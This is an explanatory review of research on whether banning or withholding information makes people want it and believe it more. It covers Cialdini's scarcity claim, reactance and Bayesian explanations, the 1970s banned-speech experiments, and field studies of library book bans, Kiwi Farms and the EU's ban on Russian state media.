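# The censorship effect: whether banning information makes people want it and believe it more

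## Cialdini's claim and the possible reasons for the effect

The censorship effect occurs when people want a message more, agree with it more, or both, because they learn that someone has banned or withheld it. It matters to anyone who restricts information, including governments, courts, schools and, more recently, AI developers that hold back findings or models they consider too dangerous to release. If the effect is strong and general, trying to contain a message can strengthen it.

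The best-known statement of the effect is in the chapter on scarcity in Robert Cialdini's *Influence*, a popular book on persuasion first published in 1984. Cialdini is an experimental social psychologist who also spent nearly three years among salespeople, fund-raisers and recruiters, often in disguise, to see how they got people to say yes. He grouped their methods under six principles. One, the scarcity principle, is that opportunities seem more valuable when they are less available. Most of his examples are ordinary goods and experiences, such as an appliance that another couple has supposedly just bought, or a tour of a temple that will soon close to outsiders.

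### What Cialdini claims

Cialdini extends the principle to information, writing that a ban "almost invariably" leaves people wanting the information more and regarding it more favourably than before. He finds the greater desire natural but is intrigued that people also come to believe in the information more without having received it. His example is a banned speech at the University of North Carolina against coed dormitories, which house both men and women. Students who learned of the ban became more opposed to coed dormitories without hearing the speech. Cialdini does not say how much their opinions changed or who banned the speech.

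Cialdini warns that people with a weak or unpopular position could win agreement by arranging for someone to restrict their message. A fringe political group might win more support by getting its views officially censored and publicising the censorship than by publicising the views themselves. It would need the publicity because a ban cannot change the minds of people who haven't heard of it. Cialdini also suggests that the people who wrote the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, may have been trying to keep new political ideas from winning support in this irrational way.

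In Cialdini's example, a student who turns against coed dormitories has come to agree with a position on university policy. This is different from believing that a factual claim is true, and the example contains no factual claim for the students to judge. It therefore does not show that a ban makes people accept false statements.

"Almost invariably" is also a strong phrase given the evidence behind it. Cialdini says that researchers have plenty of data on how people react to violent, pornographic or politically radical material, but surprisingly little on how they react to its censorship. He describes the few existing studies as highly consistent. His endnote lists five works from 1971 to 1991. One is a conference paper, and three have the same first author, Stephen Worchel.

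Later editions keep the claim. The 2021 edition, *Influence, New and Expanded*, repeats the warning about restricted messages almost word for word, though it adds a seventh principle, unity, and other new material. The publisher counts 66 new content elements, a figure the host cited on The Brainfluence Podcast's *Robert Cialdini on the New and Expanded Influence* (2021). Margin Notes' *Scarcity*, an unsigned summary of the new chapter, also includes the dormitory example. In the same edition, Cialdini does withdraw his earlier advice on how to promote something that is not yet popular, calling it mistaken.

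### Reactance, and the question of who the censor is

Cialdini's own explanation is reactance, the motivation to regain a freedom that someone has threatened or removed. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed it in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on the theory, explains that reactance arises when something threatens or eliminates a person's freedom, and that the person then tries to restore it. The person must know about the freedom and feel able to use it. People may restore a freedom directly, like the underage college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21, or indirectly, by watching or encouraging others. They may also become hostile toward whoever made the threat, and the forbidden option often becomes more attractive to them.

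A ban on a speech can threaten two freedoms. Students lose the chance to hear the speech, which would explain why they want to hear it. They may also feel that the university is trying to decide what they think about dormitories, and reactance theory covers the freedom to hold a position as well as the freedom to act. Moving towards the speaker's position is then a way to take that freedom back. Cialdini instead argues that people rarely notice that reactance has made them want something, so they explain the desire by crediting the thing with merits. If he is right, agreement should rise only in people whose desire to hear the speech rose first. If the ban directly threatens the freedom to hold an opinion, agreement could also rise in someone who has no wish to hear the speech.

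Reactance should be weak when people never thought they had access. Few citizens expect to read the minutes of a foreign cabinet, so a refusal to publish them takes away nothing they thought was theirs. Reactance should be stronger when a library removes a book that was on its shelves last week. The source of the restriction may matter too. Cialdini describes an experiment in which two-year-old boys went to a toy behind a high transparent barrier three times faster than to an equally attractive toy in the open. His endnote adds that girls of the same age did not show this difference, and suggests that girls react less to physical obstacles than to restrictions imposed by other people.

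Early researchers measured the supposed results of reactance, such as defiance or the increased attractiveness of a lost option, rather than the motivational state itself. As Rosenberg and colleagues recount, this makes it hard to tell reactance from anything else with the same results. Only in the past 20 years or so have researchers developed direct measures, typically of anger combined with negative thoughts about the message. Experiments that give people their freedom back also support reactance indirectly. In 42 experiments that Cialdini cites in the 2021 edition, adding words such as "but you are free to refuse" to a request significantly increased compliance, often more than doubling it. The reaction also depends on how people feel beforehand. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain, but no more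 than a supportive message did in people who had felt uncertain.

Balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider developed in the 1940s and 1950s, explains agreement differently. It holds that people bring their opinions closer to those of people they like and further from those of people they dislike. If a dean bans a speech, a student who dislikes the dean may infer that the dean opposes the speech and move towards its position, while a student who admires the dean should move away from it. Reactance pushes both students towards the banned position, though admiration for the censor might weaken or cancel that effect. The two theories also differ over desire, because balance theory gives the student who dislikes the dean a reason to agree with the speaker but no particular reason to want to hear the speech. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two theories by varying how much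 the audience likes the censor and measuring desire and agreement separately.

### Scarcity without a censor

The psychologists Timothy Brock and Howard Fromkin, who developed commodity theory from 1968 onwards, proposed that people value information, like goods, more when it is hard to get. A message should then be more persuasive merely because few others have it, even if nobody forbade it and the audience lost no freedom because they never expected to see it.

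The strongest support Cialdini knows for this theory is a small experiment by his student A. Knishinsky, who owned a beef-importing company and reported the study in a 1982 dissertation. Knishinsky's salespeople telephoned their regular customers, who bought for supermarkets and other food retailers, and gave each customer one of three pitches. Some heard the standard pitch. Others also heard that imported beef was likely to be scarce in the coming months. A third group heard about the shortage and learned that the news was not generally available, because it had come from the company's exclusive contacts. Both statements were true. Compared with customers who heard only the standard pitch, those who also heard about the shortage ordered more than twice as much, and those who heard that the news was exclusive ordered six times as much.

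These are large effects on real purchases, but the doubling has an ordinary explanation. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Scarcity* (2008), a blog post that retells several of Cialdini's examples, pointed out that a shortage makes shops more likely to run out, so a sensible buyer stocks up while there is still beef to buy. Another commenter replied that the irrational part was the further rise when the news was exclusive. But a buyer who hears of a shortage before competitors do can still buy at the old price, and so has good reason to buy more than a buyer who hears when everyone else does. We can't tell from the beef orders whether Knishinsky's customers found exclusive news more convincing, as commodity theory predicts, or equally convincing and more profitable.

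A laboratory study comes closer to separating scarcity from lost freedom. In *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) asked people to rate the same kind of chocolate-chip cookie from a jar that held either ten or two. People rated cookies from the jar of two as more desirable and more expensive, as commodity theory predicts. Ratings were higher still when participants first saw a jar of ten and then watched the experimenter replace it with a jar of two, and that extra rise looks like reactance. Worchel and colleagues, who tested 200 female undergraduates across two experiments, saw the results as an extension of commodity theory and suggested that reactance produced some of them. According to Margin Notes, Cialdini stresses that participants did not think the scarce cookies tasted any better.

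So people can want a thing more without thinking it is better. The economist Harvey Leibenstein described something similar, "nonfunctional demand", which is the part of the demand for a good that comes from something other than its own qualities. Verhallen's *Scarcity and consumer choice behavior* discusses this idea alongside commodity theory. If scarcity works the same way on information, it would make people want the information more without changing how much they agree with it.

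Research on products also gives reason to doubt that scarcity always makes things more appealing. The review *Scarcity tactics in marketing* notes that Lynn's 1991 meta-analysis, an early statistical pooling of studies, found that the effect on perceived value varied significantly from study to study. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, by Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, found that people were more likely to buy a scarce product when high demand had caused the scarcity than when the seller had restricted supply. A ban restricts supply, so it may have the weaker effect, though it is very uncertain whether findings about products apply to speech.

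### Publicity

A much simpler explanation is that people cannot want information they have never heard of, and a ban can bring it to their attention. The Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws public attention to it, is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who went to court over a photograph of her home. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (2015) explains that few people would have known the photograph existed if she had not tried to have it removed. This explanation does not require people to react to a lost freedom or to value rare things.

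Publicity explains why a ban increases attention to the material and creates demand among people who had not known about it. It does not explain why people who already knew about a speech would want to hear it more after the ban, or why anyone would agree with it without hearing it. Experimenters can control for publicity by telling every participant that the message exists but telling only some of them that it is banned. This is very hard to do with real bans, because people usually learn about the material and the ban at the same time.

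*Exploring the Streisand Effect* gives at least three reasons why censorship attracts attention: censorship is interesting in itself, it is a sign that the information is valuable, and it offends people, who then seek the information out in defiance. This defiance is a form of reactance. The essay also quotes the Roman historian Tacitus on writings that people sought eagerly while it was dangerous to own them and forgot once they were easy to find. Defiance would explain that pattern, but so would scarcity, or the belief that dangerous books must contain something worth the danger.

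### The ban as evidence

That last possibility raises the most serious challenge to Cialdini's reading, because it suggests that people who agree with a banned message may be reasoning well. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Scarcity* called the dormitory result "straight Bayes", meaning that it follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If a censor bans some kinds of claim more often than others, a ban is evidence about which kind the banned claim is.

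Suppose someone gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and thinks the censor bans 40% of true claims of this kind and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true and 700 false, and the censor would ban 120 of the true ones and 70 of the false ones. Since 120 of the 190 banned claims would be true, hearing of the ban should raise this person's estimate from 30% to about 63%. If the person instead thinks the censor bans 5% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the censor would ban 15 true claims and 210 false ones. Only 15 of the 225 banned claims would be true, so hearing of the ban should lower the estimate to about 7%.

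The ban raises belief from 30% to about 63% in the first case and lowers it to about 7% in the second. The change depends only on how often the censor bans true claims relative to false ones, which is four to one in the first case and one to six in the second. If the censor banned both equally often, belief would stay at 30%. People who think a government hides embarrassing facts should therefore respond to its bans differently from people who think it removes dangerous nonsense, even if both groups are reasoning correctly.

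The first censor leaves 810 claims alone, of which 180 are true, so the chance that a claim is true falls to about 22% if the censor permits it. The average over all claims, banned and permitted, is still 30%. Somebody who reasons in this way and comes to believe banned claims more must therefore believe permitted ones a little less, which reactance theory does not imply.

The commenter's own argument concerned persuasion more than truth. A university administration probably would not ban a speech that would convince nobody. The ban therefore suggests that the speech is convincing, and a student who expects to be convinced by it may as well shift toward the speaker's view now. As the commenter recognised, this holds only if the student thinks the speech would convince mainly through good reasons. If the speaker is merely good at rabble-rousing, the ban is no reason to agree with the speaker.

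Cialdini partly agrees, writing that scarcity gets some of its power from a sound shortcut, since things that are hard to get are typically better than things that are easy to get. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post called scarcity a "noisy clue" rather than a bias, and added that people can exploit our readiness to follow it. Cialdini's fringe group would do this by provoking its own censorship, which would make its message scarce without the merit that scarcity normally indicates. The trick should fail with anyone who knows that the group wanted the ban.

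Reactance explains some of Cialdini's other examples better than Bayesian reasoning does. In one, mock jurors gave more weight to a piece of evidence after the judge ruled it out than other jurors gave it when it was allowed. The commenter who defended the students conceded that these jurors had probably gone too far. They had already heard the evidence, so the ruling could not make them any surer of it. It is also hard to see how banning a familiar detergent on environmental grounds could have taught Miami residents anything about how well it cleaned.

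The Bayesian account is also too flexible as it stands, because with different assumptions about the censor it can fit a rise in belief, a fall, or no change. A rise after a ban therefore does little to confirm it. To test it, an experimenter would have to ask participants beforehand how often they think this censor suppresses true claims and how often false ones, use their answers to predict how much each person's belief should change, and compare the predictions with the actual changes.

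## Experiments on censored and secret messages

### The first experiments

Most of what Cialdini says about banned speeches comes from a few experiments in the early 1970s. Ashmore, Ramchandra and Jones presented one of the earliest at a conference in 1971. They told students that the dean had censored a speech they were due to hear in favour of a particular position. These students agreed with the position more than a control group did, whether or not they had agreed with it to begin with. *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) reports that the control students only gave their opinion on the issue. If the control students heard nothing about a speech, some of the difference may have come from the other students learning that someone was arguing for the position, rather than from the ban.

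Using a dean as the censor caused another difficulty, because if students disliked the dean, balance theory predicts the same shift as reactance does. Worchel and Arnold therefore ran an experiment in 1973 in which the censor was a group that students had rated either favourably or unfavourably. Students wanted to hear the speech more, and agreed with it more, whichever group had banned it, which supports reactance over balance theory.

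In other conditions of the same experiment, the experimenter told students about the ban but said he would overrule it and play the speech anyway. The students were free to hear the speech again, but they still knew what the censor thought of it, and their reactions now depended heavily on whether they liked the censor. When a disliked group had tried to ban the speech, students wanted to hear it more and agreed with it more than students who knew of no ban. When a liked group had tried to ban it, students wanted to hear it less, and their opinions moved away from the speaker's.

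This result is hard to explain if students were only treating the ban as evidence about the speech. They could infer the same thing from the liked group's objection whether or not the experimenter overruled it. Overruling it was, if anything, slight evidence in the speech's favour, since the experimenter evidently thought the speech fit to play. Yet agreement rose when the ban stood and fell when the experimenter lifted it. Reactance can explain the difference, since the overruling gave students their access back.

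### A liked expert as censor

The 1973 experiment used only one topic, on which students began neutral, and varied only how much they liked the censor. Worchel and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect would still occur if the censor seemed to know the subject and if the audience already had an opinion. They recruited 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina and tested them in groups of three to five, but later excluded seven who had become suspicious.

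The experimenter told some groups that they would hear a tape arguing that police should never be allowed on university campuses, a view students generally opposed. Other groups expected a tape arguing that mixed dormitories are good for university life, a view students generally supported. The experimenter then announced that the study could not go ahead because an organisation had objected to the tape. The organisation was either the YM-YWCA, a Christian association that students liked, or the John Birch Society, a far-right anti-communist organisation that they disliked. To make the censor seem expert, the experimenter also told half the groups that it had just completed a two-year study of the issue and was holding the tape back until it had analysed the results.

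The experiment had eight conditions, with six groups of students in each. Each topic had a control condition in which students expected to hear the tape and knew of no ban. The first experimenter asked students how much they wanted to hear the tape. A second experimenter, who did not know which version each group had heard, then collected their opinions in what looked like an unrelated survey. This made it harder for students to guess what the researchers hoped to find, and it made the experimenter's expectations less likely to affect the agreement ratings than the desire ratings. Because the control students also knew about the tape, publicity cannot explain the results.

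The table gives the average agreement with the tape in each condition, on a scale from 1 (agree) to 21 (disagree), so a lower number means more agreement.

| Who banned the tape | Police should never be allowed on campus | Mixed dormitories benefit campus life |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control) | 16.44 | 7.21 |
| Liked expert | 17.52 | 5.00 |
| Liked non-expert | 12.42 | 4.86 |
| Disliked expert | 10.95 | 5.42 |
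| Disliked non-expert | 11.50 | 4.99 |

In three of the four police conditions, students moved from clear disagreement to near the scale's midpoint of 11, so on average they had largely stopped opposing the position but had not come to support it. In the fourth, where a liked expert banned the tape, students disagreed with it slightly more than the control group did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The shift on dormitories was only about two points, though these students already agreed with their tape and had less room to move.

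Students' desire to hear the tapes followed the same pattern, on a scale where 1 meant wanting very much to hear the tape. For the dormitory tape, the average was 10.46 without a ban and between 4.88 and 5.86 with one. For the police tape, the average was between 4.81 and 5.43 in the three conditions where agreement rose, compared with about 10.6 in the control group, a figure inferred from the published test statistics. When the liked expert banned the police tape, the average was 13.86, so those students wanted to hear it less than the control group did. That difference was statistically significant.

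Worchel and colleagues conclude that censorship may backfire unless the audience likes the censor, sees it as an expert and already disagrees with the message. In their experiment, the YM-YWCA with its two-year study could not turn students against mixed dormitories, which they already favoured. Without the study, it could not keep them opposed to the police tape either. But the exception comes from a single condition, with six small groups of students, and would be worth replicating on other topics. Students also rated the supposed experts' expertise at only 10.42 on average, on a scale from 1 (very expert) to 21 (not expert), so a censor with a real reputation in the field might do better.

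Students also liked the YM-YWCA somewhat less when they thought it had banned a tape. On a ten-point scale where 1 means liking, they rated it 4.21, compared with 3.27 in the control groups. There was no such drop in liking in the condition where a liked expert banned the police tape. Banning a tape also did not lower students' opinion of the John Birch Society, which they already disliked.

Worchel and colleagues also suggest that a censor gains nothing by giving reasons, but their evidence for this is weak. When asked how good the censor's reason was, students in the exceptional condition thought the YM-YWCA's reason no better than other students did, although they reacted to the ban in almost the opposite way. The researchers infer that people react to the loss of freedom, whatever the reason for it. But they never tested this by giving some students a good reason and others a bad one.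 The closest they came to giving a reason was the story about the unfinished two-year study, which accompanied the claim to expertise and also implied that the ban was temporary. So we can't tell whether the expertise, the justification or the suggestion that the ban was temporary made the difference when a liked expert banned the police tape.

The design also lacked a group that learned the tape was unavailable for a dull reason, such as a broken tape player. The control students were about to hear the tape, while everyone else had just lost the chance, so some of the extra desire may have come from disappointment unrelated to censorship. Disappointment explains the change in agreement less well, since it is hard to see why missing a tape would turn anyone against campus police.

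Both statements were opinions about how to run a university, so the experiment measured agreement rather than belief.

### Cialdini's version of the evidence

Cialdini writes that the banned speech at North Carolina opposed coed dormitories and that students became more opposed to them. In the 1975 experiment, the tape favoured coed dormitories and students became more favourable. Cialdini may have made a mistake, or he may be describing the 1973 experiment, since he cites five works in his endnote without saying which one the example comes from. In their summary of the 1973 experiment, Worchel and colleagues do not name the speech's topic, saying only that students were neutral about it at first. The direction matters little for Cialdini's argument, because in both versions students move towards the position of a speech they have not heard.

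More importantly, he doesn't mention that a liked expert's ban reduced desire, or that students turned against a speech after the experimenter overruled a liked censor, though he cites the papers that report both results. Seven out of eight conditions fairly supports "almost invariably" if we count conditions. But a sensible censor would try to reproduce the eighth, by being trusted and knowledgeable and by banning things the audience already dislikes. In the 1975 experiment, the experimenter told a few students at a time a story about a tape being banned, but readers of *Influence* may imagine a university cancelling a public speech.

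### Age limits and inadmissible evidence

Cialdini adds two studies that involve no banned speech. In one, which Zellinger and colleagues published in 1974, Purdue University undergraduates saw advertisements for a novel. Half saw it described as for adults only, restricted to readers aged 21 and over. These students wanted to read the book more than the others did and expected to like it more. Cialdini treats this as another response to restriction, and it may be, but people can also infer a novel's content from its age limit. A student who enjoys explicit books would have good reason to expect to enjoy this one, even if the limit did not threaten anyone's freedom. Expecting to enjoy a novel also doesn't involve agreeing with it or believing any factual claim.

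The other study was part of a University of Chicago Law School project that Broeder described in 1959. Thirty experimental juries, made up of people on jury duty who agreed to take part, heard a recorded case about a woman injured by a careless driver and decided how much he should pay her. They awarded an average of $33,000 when the driver said he had no insurance and $37,000 when he said he was insured. When he said he was insured and the judge told the jury to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000. The driver's insurance therefore added $4,000 to the average award when jurors were allowed to consider it and $13,000 when they were told not to.

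The $46,000 figure is striking, but the study divided only thirty juries among three versions of a case. The judge's instruction may also have worked by drawing attention to a remark that jurors would otherwise have half forgotten. In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch, Culhane and colleagues (2006) pooled 48 studies and found that inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after a judge told jurors to ignore it. This is a weaker result than the Chicago one, because jurors can fail to ignore evidence without giving it extra weight. The pooled studies also suggested that jurors comply better when the judge explains the ruling. If so, Worchel and colleagues were probably too quick to conclude that reasons make no difference.

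### Secret documents

None of these studies asked people whether a banned factual claim was true. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) came closer, with three experiments on foreign policy. People gave secret information more weight than public information when they recommended a policy. They also judged government documents to be of higher quality when they were supposedly secret, and thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions relied on secret information. This habit is the secrecy heuristic of the title.

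Labeling information secret is different from banning a speech. Participants could read the material, so they had not lost any freedom, and nobody was trying to stop an argument from spreading. The experiments show that a secrecy label can make people rate the same information more highly. This is not obviously a mistake, since governments do keep some of their best intelligence secret. These ratings are also closer to a measure of belief than opinions about dormitories are, because they are judgments of the information's quality.

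### "Forbidden" headlines

Victoria Parker and colleagues tested belief directly in *Alluring or Alarming?*, a set of three studies about COVID-19. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes the work in the PsyPost news article *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*. In the first study, 1,000 people, balanced between liberals and conservatives, read headlines about the possible laboratory origin of the virus, alternative treatments and the risks of vaccines. Half of them saw neutral headlines. The others saw versions with claims that someone was hiding the truth from them or that nobody was allowed to talk about it. Everyone then rated how attractive and believable the headlines were.

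Liberals found the "forbidden" headlines less attractive and less believable than the neutral ones, while conservatives rated both kinds highly. Conservatives believed the headlines more than liberals did, but the claim of censorship does not seem to have increased their belief. The gap between the two groups grew because liberals believed less. The average reader of these headlines became more sceptical, contrary to what Cialdini would lead us to expect.

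The second study suggests why. The researchers asked 390 people to imagine that someone had censored information on the same topics, and to say what they would conclude. Liberals tended to think that the information was false or harmful, while conservatives tended to think that it was valuable and that powerful people were suppressing it. Both groups treated censorship as evidence but differed in what they thought censors usually suppress, which fits the Bayesian account well. The study does not fully test that account, though, because its participants were not the people whose belief the first study had measured.

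In the third study, the researchers tested how well people reason about a claim they think is forbidden. Some of them had already written, in the description of a pilot study called *Forbidden Knowledge* (Facciani, Wilson and colleagues, 2023), that such framing makes people less critical. In the third study, 973 people read a headline about vaccine risks, in a "forbidden" or a neutral version, and then an invented article with figures on severe symptoms. Readers who worked out the proportions would find that vaccination did not increase the risk. Liberals mostly got this right whichever headline they had seen, and so did conservatives who had seen the neutral one. Conservatives who had seen the "forbidden" headline were more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the vaccine increased the risk.

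This is the best evidence here that a claim of censorship can lead people to believe something false. It is quite different from the effect Cialdini describes, because these people had the information in front of them and misread it. On every topic, the supposedly forbidden claim suited conservatives. Liberals might do the same with a claim that suited them, such as a suppressed report on pollution by an oil company, but these studies did not test this.

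### Telling people that the message is censored

Cialdini warned that a fringe group might win support by getting itself censored and publicising the censorship. Kuru and Zhang (2026), in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, tested something close to the publicity part of this strategy. In January 2024 they surveyed 900 adults in Singapore, most of whom read false claims about either COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food. Some versions used plain language, while others used invented statistics and a scientific tone. Half of the false messages ended with a paragraph, written with capital letters and exclamation marks, saying that the media and big drug companies were censoring the claims.

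The accusation made the messages slightly less credible, by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Kuru and Zhang's *Analytical rationale, pre-registration, and additional analysis appendix* (2026). Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that it would make the messages more persuasive. The 1975 students who changed their minds about police on campus moved in the opposite direction, by between a fifth and just over a quarter of the scale. The accusation also seems to have offset much of the credibility that the invented statistics added. Messages with statistics alone were 0.09 more credible than plain messages with neither feature. Messages with both were only 0.03 more credible than plain messages, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

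Several differences might explain why the two experiments had such different results. The students in 1975 were denied a message they had expected to hear, and they learned of the ban from an experimenter with no apparent interest in the matter. The Singaporeans could read the message on their screens, and the complaint of censorship came from the people trying to persuade them. The shouting style may also have put readers off. Kuru and Zhang tested the accusation and the style together, so their result does not show how people would respond to a calm statement that a regulator had removed an article. They also note that Singaporeans trust their institutions more than people in many other countries do.

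The accusation of censorship did seem to help among participants who strongly believed that self-serving elites control science and suppress dissent. In this group, invented statistics were associated with a lower intention to get vaccinated when the message also complained of censorship, and a higher intention when it did not. Kuru and Zhang rightly call this finding provisional, since the effect was small and did not appear in how credible these participants found the messages.

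Complaining of censorship also failed to help a message in an earlier trial of the same idea, with 1,225 people in Singapore. In the *Pilot study appendix* (2026), Kuru and Zhang report that people were less willing to share a false message about vaccine deaths if it included the complaint. They believed messages that combined the complaint with invented statistics more than messages with the complaint alone, though the effects were small. But only 141 of the 597 people who had seen the complaint picked it out when asked what the message contained, so it may have had little effect because most readers didn't notice it.

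## What happened when real material was banned

### Detergent in Miami

On 1 January 1972, Dade County in Florida, which includes Miami, banned laundry detergents containing phosphates to reduce water pollution. Some residents smuggled the detergent in from neighbouring counties or stockpiled it before the ban began. Seven to nine weeks into the ban, Mazis (*Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, 1975) compared 76 women in Miami with 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal. Each woman rated the phosphate detergent she had used most over the previous six months on seven qualities, from 1 (poor) to 11 (absolutely perfect). The Miami ratings were higher on all seven and averaged about 8.6, compared with 8.0 in Tampa.

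Mazis made the two groups as similar as possible by interviewing only white, English-speaking, middle-income mothers who lived in houses and had mainly used phosphate brands. But nobody had asked them for ratings before the ban, so we don't know whether opinions in Miami rose. Women there may always have thought more highly of their detergent, perhaps because the local water or the popular brands were different. Interviewing more women would not have solved this, because with only two cities, any lasting difference between them looks like an effect of the ban.

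Even if the ban raised the ratings, reactance may not be the reason. The ban also forced Miami women to try the substitutes, and Mazis acknowledges that weeks of washing with a weaker product may have made the old one look better. Another possible explanation, from *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018), is that people think a product does its main job better when it does harm in some other way.

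Mazis found a comparison within Miami more convincing. One manufacturer had quickly removed the phosphates from all its detergents and kept the brand names, so its customers could keep buying their usual brand, while other women had to switch. The 44 switchers rated their phosphate-free detergent about a point lower than the 23 non-switchers rated theirs, and were much more likely to think it cost more to use. However, the two groups rated the banned detergents almost identically. Mazis concluded that the women had reacted mainly by disliking the substitute, not by valuing the banned product more. He added that the old detergents were already rated highly, which left less room for their ratings to rise.

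### Library books

*Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) avoids the main weakness of the Miami study, because it includes lending records from before the bans and covers many more places. The records come from 38 states and run from January 2021 to June 2022. School districts and public libraries had banned 468 of the books in the sample. The researchers concentrated on the 25 most banned titles, many of which deal with race, gender or sexuality.

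The researchers used staggered difference-in-differences. They measured how much borrowing of each title changed after its first ban anywhere in the country, and compared this with the change over the same months in 349 unbanned books that had previously been borrowed about as often. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changes library borrowing in general, such as school holidays. The design is "staggered" because the first bans came in different months for different titles, so one unusual month could not easily produce the result. It assumes that, without the bans, borrowing would have changed in the same way for both groups of books. This is plausible, since borrowing of the two groups had moved together over the four months before the bans.

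Over the six months after a title's first ban, its circulation rose by 12% relative to the comparison books, which the researchers had deliberately chosen from different subjects. They found much the same increase when they compared the banned titles with unbanned books on the same subjects, which suggests that a general rise in interest in race and gender doesn't explain it.

Circulation of the banned books rose by 11.2% even in states without bans. Readers there could still borrow the books as easily as before, so they weren't reacting to a loss of their own freedom, but they were now more likely to have heard of the books. Children in Seattle also borrowed the books about 19% more after bans began in other states, and the increase came from children who had not recently borrowed books about race or gender.

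Borrowing rose by about 25% for banned titles by authors who had written fewer books, but not for those by more experienced authors. Publicity explains this well, since news of a ban does little to make a famous author better known. Reactance could still have played a part, because people sometimes try to restore a freedom on someone else's behalf. A reader in Seattle might borrow a book to protest against a school board in Texas, but would have as much reason to choose a banned book by a famous author as one by an unknown author.

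The effect also varied with attention on Twitter. Titles that received a lot of it gained about 25%, and the rest showed no clear change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues counted tweets from after the bans as well as before, and people tweet about books they are already reading, which slightly weakens the evidence that publicity caused the gains. They found that discussion of the banned titles rose only after the bans, so the tweets are unlikely to have caused the bans.

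Circulation rose by about 12.5% in states with bans and by 11.2% elsewhere, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers also ran an analysis that assumed a ban in one state has no effect on readers in another, and this gave a rise of 34% in the states with bans. They take this as a sign that the effect is stronger close to the ban, though the assumption is hard to reconcile with the rise in states that had no bans. A stronger local effect could come from reactance among people who had lost access. It could also come from publicity, because local newspapers covered bans in their own state more than bans elsewhere.

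The researchers found no measurable change in lending for the other 443 titles, about 95% of those banned. Libraries had removed most of these only in batches of eight or more books, so no single title received much attention. The lending records are totals for whole states, so they could hide a small local rise, or a fall at the libraries that removed the books.

The study measured demand rather than agreement or belief. The 25 titles' average rating on Goodreads, a book review website, rose relative to that of the comparison books. But most reviewers had presumably read the books, and some may have given high ratings in protest.

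These bans were also unusually easy to get around because they applied to single school districts or library systems, while the same books remained on sale everywhere. Such a ban gives a book national publicity but restricts very few people. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that their results do not show what would happen if the federal government banned a book nationwide.

### How long the attention lasts

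The rise in borrowing is an average over six months, during which the 25 titles kept attracting new bans. A single act of suppression may hold people's attention for a much shorter time. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) examines technology companies' attempts to shut down Kiwi Farms, an internet forum whose members harass transgender people and others. On 3 September 2022, after a public campaign, the company Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from attacks meant to overload it. The next day, Google searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits to its web addresses roughly doubled. Elsewhere, the paper gives the peak as about 50% more visits and 85% more visitors. Searches and visits fell sharply within days.

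Other companies then withdrew their services, and the forum went completely offline for about a week in September and another in October. It came back, but by the end of the year its traffic, posts and active users had all fallen by about half. Around 87% of its casual users had left, along with half of its core members. The campaign also brought in many newcomers, whose posts became more toxic over their first few weeks. Still, halving the forum's activity seems to outweigh a few days of extra attention, at least over the four months that Vu and colleagues observed.

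Vu and colleagues also did not measure anyone's beliefs, and the extra searches and visits are weak evidence of what people thought of the forum. Some visitors may have been sympathetic, but others were probably journalists, opponents or people who had just seen the news.

### Bans that reduced an audience

The publicity a ban creates does not always outweigh its restriction of access, even when the ban is front-page news. On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets Russia Today and Sputnik. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2025) used a language model to identify pro-Russian tweets among about 678,000 tweets about the war, and compared users in five EU countries with users in Britain and Switzerland, which had no comparable ban at the time.

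Over the two weeks after the ban, EU users posted 10.9% fewer pro-Russian tweets, relative to the British and Swiss users, on days when they posted about the war. The fall was about twice as large among users with links to the banned outlets, direct or through other users, as among those with none. The comparison would have exaggerated the fall if publicity about the ban had made British and Swiss users post more pro-Russian material, but this does not seem to have happened, since the pro-Russian share of their tweets also fell slightly.

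Caesmann and colleagues argue that the outlets had supplied other users with topics and arguments. After the ban, pro-Russian tweets in the EU covered fewer topics and had less in common with what the outlets were promoting that day. The researchers found no sign that other pro-Russian users posted more to fill the gap.

An earlier version of the study was less favourable to the ban. *Censorship to defend democracy*, by Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, reported that the effect faded within days and that the most active pro-Russian users responded by producing more. That version scored tweets by how closely they resembled those of the Russian and Ukrainian governments. Both versions found an immediate fall in pro-Russian content, so that finding is fairly secure. It is much less clear how long the fall lasted and whether other users made up for it.

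People can stop posting an opinion without giving it up, particularly if they fear being banned next. The study therefore does not show that fewer people believed the Russian account of the war. The researchers did measure one belief, in a survey of 900 people in Germany, France and Italy in July 2025. Those who read about the ban were slightly less inclined to agree that the EU protects free speech and independent media. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, small enough that it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the ban slightly hurt the EU's reputation, much as the YM-YWCA in the 1975 experiment became less popular with students who thought it had banned a tape.

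Censorship can also work because people have little interest in what they are missing. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past China's internet controls. Free access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information, as it should have if people almost always want what a censor forbids. Other students also received temporary encouragement to visit foreign news sites, and they kept reading sensitive news after it ended.

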